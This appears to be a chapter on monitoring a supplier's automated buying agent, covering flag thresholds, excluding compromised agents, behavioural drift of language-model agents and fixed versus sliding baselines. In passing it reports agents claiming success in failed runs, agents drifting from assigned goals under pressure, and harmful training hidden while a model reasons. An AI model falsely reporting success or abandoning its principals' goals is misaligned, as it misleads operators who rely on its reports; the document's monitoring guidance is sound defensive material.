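The formula that turns costs into a threshold gives a different threshold for each response. Suppose that holding and reviewing a genuine order costs $5, while shipping 30 unwanted cartridges costs $120. Holding the order is worthwhile if the chance that it is unwanted is at least 5/125, or 4%. If excluding the buying agent for a day costs $2,000 and leaving an intruder in control costs $10,000, excluding the agent is worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is at least 2,000/12,000, or about 17%.

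### An order for 130 cartridges

The buying agent's order for 130 cartridges passes all six fixed checks, but the detector flags it because its size is three standard deviations above average. The flag is weak evidence of a problem. If the agent sends 750 ordinary orders a year and their sizes follow a bell curve, about one a year will be at least this large by chance. The supplier doesn't ship until the next morning, so it can hold the order for the rest of the day with almost no disruption.

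The supplier's program first asks the buying agent for the number of the approved purchase request. Asking "Is 130 correct?" would achieve little, because an intruder would say yes, and so might a language model that had made a mistake. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues tested language-model agents on services that had changed without notice. When the services had complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

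The program then looks up the request in the factory's purchasing system, which the agent cannot edit. If the request is for 130 cartridges, the program releases the order and logs the flag. Otherwise it sends the order to a reviewer, together with:

- the original message and the parsed row, including units
- the anomaly score and the column responsible for it
- the agent's recent orders for this item, and those from the same weeks last year
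- recent changes to the agent's model, prompt and tools, and to the supplier's parser
- the purchase request, if there is one, and the factory's stock level
- other recent flags, for this agent and for similar ones

If the request is for 100 cartridges, the agent probably made a mistake. The reviewer corrects the order and compares the agent's other recent orders with their requests. If there is no request, the reviewer calls the purchasing department on the number in the contract, not one given in the message. Until someone explains the order, the supplier can limit the agent to 120 cartridges per order and three orders a day. The reviewer also records the decision and the reason, which gives the supplier a labeled example for setting thresholds later.

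Holding a message also carries a risk, because its meaning can change before it is released. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol called a tool without naming a recipient, so the tool used its default. When an update changed that default while a call was waiting for permission, the call went to the new recipient in all 12 cases. Similarly, if the supplier changed its default unit from single cartridges to boxes of ten, releasing the order for 130 would ship 1,300 cartridges. The program should repeat its checks before releasing an order, using the rules that applied when the agent sent it.

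### Excluding an agent

Frost and Nieße tested exclusion in their simulated energy community, where one energy-control agent sent false power values. The simulation ran normally until the attack began at step 20, and a controller responded at step 36 by excluding the agent. The margins for each measure were its lowest and highest values during normal operation.

| Measure | During the attack | After central exclusion | After local exclusion |
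|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a solution | Within margins | Within margins | Within margins |
| Quality of the solution | Outside margins | Within margins | Within margins |
| Number of messages | Within margins | Within margins | Sometimes above margins |

The central controller sent every agent a new communication plan that left out the compromised agent. A local controller knows only its own agent's neighbors, so it warned them and they warned theirs, which took many more messages. Frost and Nieße consider the extra traffic acceptable unless bandwidth is scarce.

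A result back within the margins is no worse than the worst normal result, but it may still be worse than average.

The paper also describes two-level control, in which a local controller warns its neighbors and reports to a central one. Frost tested this in later simulations. Central, local and two-level control all kept the quality of the final solutions within the margins, with no significant difference between them (p-values from 0.11 to 0.96). This does not prove that they work equally well, because the controllers often had little harm to prevent. Even without a controller, false values often barely affected the final solution, since the compromised agent altered only some of its messages and the other agents could keep an earlier, better solution.

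Excluding the agent that runs a wind turbine also removes the turbine from the plan, even if the turbine still works. Frost therefore had another agent take over the device. After an attack with false values, the number of messages stayed outside the margins when the agent was only excluded, but returned to normal once another agent took over its task. A local controller can reassign a task only if it knows the device's type and how to reach it. In a harsher test, up to half of the agents shut down. Without a controller, the remaining agents often found no solution, but with any of the three kinds of control, their solutions stayed within the margins.

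Frost also tried combining the flags from local and central detectors. The local detector alone had an F1 of 0.52. Giving the central detector a 25% weight lowered this to 0.36, and the central detector alone scored 0.21. Frost then gave the central observer simple rules instead, such as checking whether an agent had stopped replying.

Frost warns that excluding an agent over a false alarm has far-reaching effects, and suggests that a controller could wait for several similar anomalies first. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, ten normal messages have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one false alarm but only a 0.01% chance of causing three or more. But one parser bug can cause several false alarms in a row, and an intruder may need only one message to do serious harm. Local exclusion also lets a compromised agent accuse a healthy one, so neighbors should check the evidence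 before acting on a warning.

If the supplier excludes the buying agent, it should also review the agent's open orders, and the factory needs another way to order cartridges. A replacement that runs on a language model should not inherit the old agent's conversation history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had language-model agents trade simulated stocks for maximum profit while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced this simulation, found that every model departed from its goal to some extent. The newer models in the 2026 study kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over a history in which the older GPT-4o-mini had strayed from the goal, several kept straying. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Each test had ten runs, and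 results often varied widely between them.

### Why normal behavior changes

Many flags come from drift, a change over time in what is normal for an agent. The buying agent may get a new model, prompt or tool, start dealing with a new partner, or order more in a busy season.

The model behind an agent can change without the operator's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly tests of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer language models. Each test sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens in the reply. In more than four months, the tests found 37 suspected unannounced changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The test can detect a single step of extra training and also reacts to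 changes in hardware, so many of these changes may have had no noticeable effect on an agent.

Two other studies report large changes in behavior. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested a chat model rather than an agent, found that ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behavior in conversations from August 2025. In October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on self-adapting agents with the same dated version of GPT-4o. Its main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that the model had changed without notice, but a software fault in the experiment could also explain the zeros.

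Small edits to a prompt can also change a model's behavior. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) moved a tool's description into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. For three small models, this changed the highest rate of tool calls across several wordings of the task by 24 to 51 percentage points.

**Tools.** *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined successive versions of 515 tool servers and found changes ranging from a reworded description to the removal of a tool. After such a change, the message an agent usually sends can be wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a calendar service renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the old version still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants. Across tests with complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience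 succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no experience.

A detector that compares these requests with the agent's history will find nothing unusual. The service should reject fields it does not recognize. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the stored result helped but more than doubled the number of model calls.

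**Long runs.** Behavior can also shift within a single session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 steps and asked test questions only in the copies, so the questions could not affect the session. They compared the answers with those given after filler text of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model might name a favorite programming language instead of saying it had no preferences. The shift often appeared by the first measurement, and condensing the conversation did not reliably undo it.

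After long sessions, models also wrote longer free-text answers and broke format instructions more often, while their tool calls on the same task became more accurate. A baseline for message length may therefore need to account for session length, but one for structured orders probably does not. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation rather than from running agents.

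### Planned and unexplained changes

The operator should keep a dated log of changes to each agent and record the expected effect of each change in advance. A planned change explains a departure from the baseline only if both the timing and the affected fields match. For example, opening a second plant can explain larger orders from that date, but not a new bank account. An intruder who knows about the opening may time an attack for that week, so large orders still need matching purchase requests.

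Checking which agents changed also helps. If every agent on one model changes on the same day, the model is the likely cause. If only the buying agent changes, the cause is more likely its prompt, its tools or an intruder. For a suspected seasonal change, the operator can look at the same weeks in earlier years.

Providers' public records can explain some changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

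For changes with no such record, the operator can send the agent a fixed set of test requests and compare the results with earlier ones. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, such as from placing an order to refusing. The operator should also compare quantities, because this measure misses a change from ordering 100 cartridges to ordering 130.

Some differences will be noise, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares an unchanged model with itself. If two runs of the old agent differ on 7 of 100 requests, a new version that differs on 9 is no cause for concern, but one that differs on 30 is. Each type of behavior also needs its own check, because an overall score missed a shift that affected only some types.

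Kaplan also trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its answers were visibly worse. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money should therefore repeat the test requests.

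### Fixed and sliding baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone replaces it. A sliding window covers only recent messages, such as those from the past four weeks, so it adapts without any work from the operator, but it can also start to treat a fault as normal.

Suppose an error in the buying agent's stock forecast raises its average order by 2 cartridges every week. The fixed baseline has an average of 100, and the sliding baseline is the average of the previous four weeks. Both have a standard deviation of about 10.

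| Week | Average order | Sliding baseline | Standard score, sliding | Standard score, fixed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 110 | 105 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 120 | 115 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 130 | 125 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 150 | 145 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The sliding baseline stays 5 cartridges below the average order, so the score never rises above 0.5 however long the fault lasts. Against the fixed baseline, the average order reaches the three-deviation limit in week 15. By then, at 15 orders a week, the factory has bought 3,600 excess cartridges for $14,400.

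Comparing weekly averages with the fixed baseline is much faster. The average of 15 orders has a standard deviation of 10/√15, or about 2.6, so week 4's average of 108 is already 3.1 standard deviations too high. The excess is then only 300 cartridges. The same comparison with the sliding baseline levels off at about 1.7 standard deviations and never raises a flag. (A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would also work.)

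The two studies of model endpoints each used one of these baselines. Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. Two days after a sudden change, both sets come from the new model and the difference disappears. A gradual enough change might never stand out. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* compared each day's responses with 50 recorded at the start, so a change stayed visible and the researchers could require it to last at least four days.

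A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. If the factory really is growing, the detector will flag more and more good orders. The best compromise is usually to update the fixed baseline only after someone has reviewed the change, and to run a sliding window beside it to catch sudden jumps. Each review should compare the new baseline with the original one, because ten approved increases of 5% that each look harmless will raise the average order from 100 to 163.

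### Recording a new baseline

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a new model version like any other software update, with written rules for acceptable behavior and a check that blocks any update that breaks them. An operator could run the fixed test requests at this stage, before the new version sends any real orders. This works only for updates that the operator controls or hears about in time.

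The first messages after a change may not be typical. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured tool use by agents running on 20 language models in environments that changed between tasks. The agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.70 on the first affected task and 11.21 by the fourth. A baseline recorded from the first task alone would be too high. The operator should wait for the numbers to settle before recording a new baseline, and rely on range checks and human review until then.

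The supplier needs a new baseline only for the columns that the change should affect. A new model may write longer messages or reply faster, but it gives the factory no reason to use more cartridges. The supplier can therefore keep the old baseline for quantities, which avoids waiting months for enough new orders. If quantities change after a model update, the supplier should investigate before accepting them as normal. It should also keep a copy of every baseline it replaces, in case the operator returns to the old version.
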